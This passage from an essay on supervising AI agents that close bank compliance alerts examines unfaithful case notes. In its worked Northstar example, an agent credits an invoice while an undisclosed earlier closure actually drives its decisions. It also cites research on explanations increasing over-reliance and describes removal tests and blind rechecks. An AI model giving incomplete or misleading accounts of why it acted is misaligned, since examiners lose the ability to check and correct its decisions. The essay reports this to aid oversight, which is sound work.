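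The third question is how the agent will handle future alerts. Suppose the next hundred customers have earlier closures on file but no receipts. An examiner who believed the note about Northstar's receipts would expect the agent to escalate many of these alerts, but an agent that follows earlier closures would close most of them. The note can therefore mislead the examiner about later alerts even if it justifies closing Northstar's. In the invented removal test, the agent still closed the alert in 85% of runs without the invoice, so it would close about 85 of a hundred alerts that had an earlier closure and no invoice.

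An examiner can read many notes without finding a mistake. In Huyut's sanctions test, the models described the date-of-birth evidence correctly in over 98% of alerts, so almost any rationale an examiner picked would have looked accurate on that point. The mistakes were in a small number of closures. One model, gemma-4-31b, cleared 17 listed persons along with about 1,650 innocent customers, excluding customers affected by an error in the test data. An examiner who checked 50 of those closures at random would have about a 60% chance of finding none of the 17. The chance of missing them all would be higher at a real bank, where listed persons are much rarer.

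Huyut recommends drawing the sample for human review from the closed alerts, because those carry the risk. The reviewer also needs the original records, because in 11 of the 17 cases the model had wrongly classified the customer's name as different from the listed one, and a reader could see the error only by checking the sanctions entry.

### Why the log might be enough

A bank could reply that the supervisory standard requires it only to give the examiner good reasons for a decision, not to explain how its software reached it. Analysts have always written down their reasons after deciding, and nobody makes them repeat the decision to test those reasons. On this view, if a second investigator can start from the logged records and reach the same disposition, the bank has shown that the closure was sound, and the agent's real reason doesn't matter in practice.

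Psychology research strengthens this argument by showing that people are often wrong about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them. A version with four different nightgowns and 378 people also showed a position effect.

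In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Almost all the students remembered the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

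People also say they were influenced by things that made no difference to them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who read it said it had made the passage more moving. The Northstar note has both faults, since it omits the earlier closure and credits the invoice for a decision it barely affected.

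Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials (13%), and in at most 26% when the researchers counted every later sign of suspicion. Many participants who missed the swap explained the choice anyway, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. Raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Researchers call this choice blindness, and *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applies the method to investments and pensions.

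### Where the comparison with analysts breaks down

These experiments don't show how often a bank analyst's note is wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations where they expected people to misjudge an influence. They also thought that people report an influence accurately when it is both noticeable and a plausible cause. An old closure in a customer's file is both, so an analyst who followed one might well say so. Later critics disputed their broader conclusion, and a reanalysis of one of Nisbett's studies found evidence that people did have some access to their own reasoning. But the bank is right that examiners have never had proof that analysts' notes are faithful. It seems fair to hold an agent's note to the same standard when judging one past closure.

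But a bank can give the same agent the Northstar file twenty times, with and without the earlier closure, and the agent starts each run with no memory of the others. An analyst can't be tested this way. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare many shoppers to discover the effect of position, because a shopper who had already chosen a pair of stockings would remember doing so. Banks accept an analyst's word partly because they have nothing better, but they can check an agent's explanation with repeated runs, at least while the model is still available.

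A hidden influence can also do more damage in a single agent than in a team of analysts. Suppose each analyst has a one-in-ten chance of having a habit of following earlier closures, and anyone with the habit wrongly closes a fifth of their alerts. Twenty analysts with 50 alerts each would make 20 wrong closures on average. If their habits are independent, there is a 99% chance that the total is 50 or less. A single agent with the same chance of the habit, handling all 1,000 alerts, would also make 20 wrong closures on average, but it would have a 90% chance of making none and a 10% chance of making 200.

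Analysts who share a trainer or a manager may share habits too, which narrows the difference. Correcting one agent is also easier than retraining twenty people, but the bank has to discover the problem first. If one analyst closes far more alerts than the others, a manager can see it in the monthly figures. If one agent handles every alert, the manager has nothing to compare it with. The agent's notes will also be consistent, which an examiner could easily mistake for a sign of quality.

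### What an explanation does to the person checking it

A misleading note may do harm even if the examiner judges the evidence directly. Several experiments suggest that people check an AI system's decision less critically after reading an explanation for it.

Two of these studies used financial material. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI system's prediction and explanations of it. They relied on the system too much, and more so when a language model discussed the explanations with them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass. All saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw a written explanation.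 The explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly change their accuracy.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment covering 3,002 screening decisions by 228 evaluators. AI recommendations improved the decisions. Adding a written rationale made evaluators comply more often but did not improve their decisions further. Evaluators with either kind of AI help were 19% more likely to side with the recommendation, especially when rejecting an idea. Closing an alert is similar to rejecting an idea, because a closed alert also gets no further attention.

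Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit and the harm separately in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. They gave 257 medical students 15 prescription cases each, with advice from GPT-4o that was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. The overall effect was positive:

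0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points.

A bank whose agent is usually right might therefore see better decisions on average. But reviewers check closures mainly to catch the wrong ones, and explanations did harm in those cases. Even capable students who were suitably unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points when the advice was wrong.

Having reviewers decide before they read the explanation isn't enough either. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers and record their own decision before seeing the AI system's. In the second half, they also had each candidate's personality rating, which they knew the system lacked. Showing its reasoning still raised their agreement with it from 77.3% to between 81% and 82%. The rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 points when the reasoning was hidden,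 but by only 15.0 when they saw a long version. Similarly, an examiner who knows that wholesalers like Northstar rarely take cash might make less use of that outside knowledge after reading a good note.

The evidence is mixed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. With explanations from a language model, they recovered from wrong AI answers 47.5% of the time, up from 27.5%, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. The explanations probably helped because such a question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, whereas the Northstar note is of little use without the file. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, similarly expect auditors to judge evidence on its merits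 when they get specific explanations, and to fall back on rules of thumb when they don't.

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, tested 200 people on a price-estimation task. Explanations made the system more transparent, which directly reduced how often people abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice. But explanations also led people to take more wrong advice by increasing their trust in the system's competence and making them feel that it bore more of the responsibility. Gies Business (2026) reports research on the opposite error, in which auditors who felt that their AI skills were inadequate defensively discounted good AI-supported advice.

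People don't always want an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans. Some explanations revealed that the AI system penalised non-white or female borrowers, and participants who saw this were more likely to overrule it. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A bank that saves money on each alert the agent closes automatically might have a similar motive not to run tests that could reveal a hidden influence on the agent's decisions.

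None of these experiments varied whether the explanation was faithful, but one suggests that readers can't tell whether it is. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. One group of 25 saw R1's own reasoning trace. Another saw an argument for the answer that a different model had written afterwards, and that therefore played no part in producing the answer. In 56.5% of cases, participants who saw the trace said it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. For those who saw the other model's argument, the figure was 83.0%.

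The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that one-sided explanations raised acceptance of both correct and wrong AI answers. The figures support this mainly for correct answers. People accepted 54.2% of wrong answers with no explanation, 54.0% with the trace, 58.0% with the one-sided argument, and 46.9% when the explanation argued both for and against the answer. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could account for these differences. A case note that states the best reason for escalating as well as the reason for closing would still be worth testing.

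After one month of use, three analysts at OCBC told Zhang and colleagues that the written narratives reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts. That helps people with hundreds of alerts to review, but it doesn't show that they caught more mistakes, and they may have saved some of that effort by checking less. An examiner can reduce the risk by writing down a view based on the transactions and documents before opening the case note. In the hiring experiment, this order didn't remove the effect of the AI system's reasoning, but it left a record of what each person thought before reading it.

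### The Northstar file in three stages

At first the examiner has only the alert and the case note: "Outgoing wire of $28,200 matches supplier invoice on file. No further action." The note shows that the bank closed the alert and recorded a reason. It doesn't prove that the invoice exists or show whether an agent, an analyst or a template produced the text. The examiner can already see that it doesn't explain three cash deposits just under $10,000.

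The bank then hands over the tool log, with everything the tools returned. Before closing the alert, the agent requested the transactions, the invoice, the earlier alert and the customer file. The examiner can now rule out several possibilities:

- The agent made up the invoice. A document for $28,200 is there, although the log can't show whether the customer forged it.
- The agent saw only some of the deposits. The transaction tool returned all three, and the wire.
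- The agent cited an invoice it had never opened.

The agent opened everything before it recorded the closure. If it had recorded the closure before opening the invoice, the order of events would also have ruled out the invoice as the cause.

The log also shows that the agent never looked for sales records or asked anyone at the bank to contact Northstar about the cash. If the bank's procedure requires either step, the examiner has found a breach, whatever the agent's reason for closing the alert. The examiner can also read the earlier alert, which concerned one large wire and no cash, so its closure is weak evidence about these deposits.

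The invoice, the earlier closure and the owner's name all remain possible causes of the decision. If the bank has a reasoning trace that gives the earlier closure as the reason, that is good evidence that the closure was a cause, but a trace that doesn't mention the closure can't rule it out.

Finally, the bank produces its test results. In the removal test on the Northstar file, only removing the earlier closure made much difference, so the invoice almost certainly doesn't explain most of the agent's closures of this file. To find out whether Northstar was a special case, the bank ran 200 other alerts with and without their earlier closures. The agent closed 170 with them and 110 without, and only 12 of the 170 closure notes mentioned the old decision. So the influence is widespread, and the agent rarely discloses it. In an audit of 400 matched pairs, changing the customer's name altered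 ten dispositions, five in each direction. That rules out an average effect larger than about 2 percentage points, but names could still affect decisions about a few particular customers.

Earlier closures can be good evidence, so these results don't show that the agent is wrong to follow them. To judge that, the examiner needs the blind recheck, in which investigators reviewed 300 closed alerts without seeing the agent's notes or the earlier dispositions. They would have escalated nine. Eight of those nine were among the 100 alerts whose earlier closure concerned a different kind of activity. If errors were unrelated to the type of earlier closure, at least eight of the nine would fall in that group only about once in 1,000 such checks. The examiner can conclude that the agent gives too much weight to closures that have little to do with the new alert, and can ask the bank to reopen similar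 alerts.

A bank that has run no such tests can still give the examiner enough to judge the Northstar closure and most of the procedure, but not enough to predict how the agent will handle the next hundred alerts. Even with all the test results, the examiner can't be certain what caused the one closure in the archive. The bank should reopen that alert in any case, because nothing in the file explains the cash.
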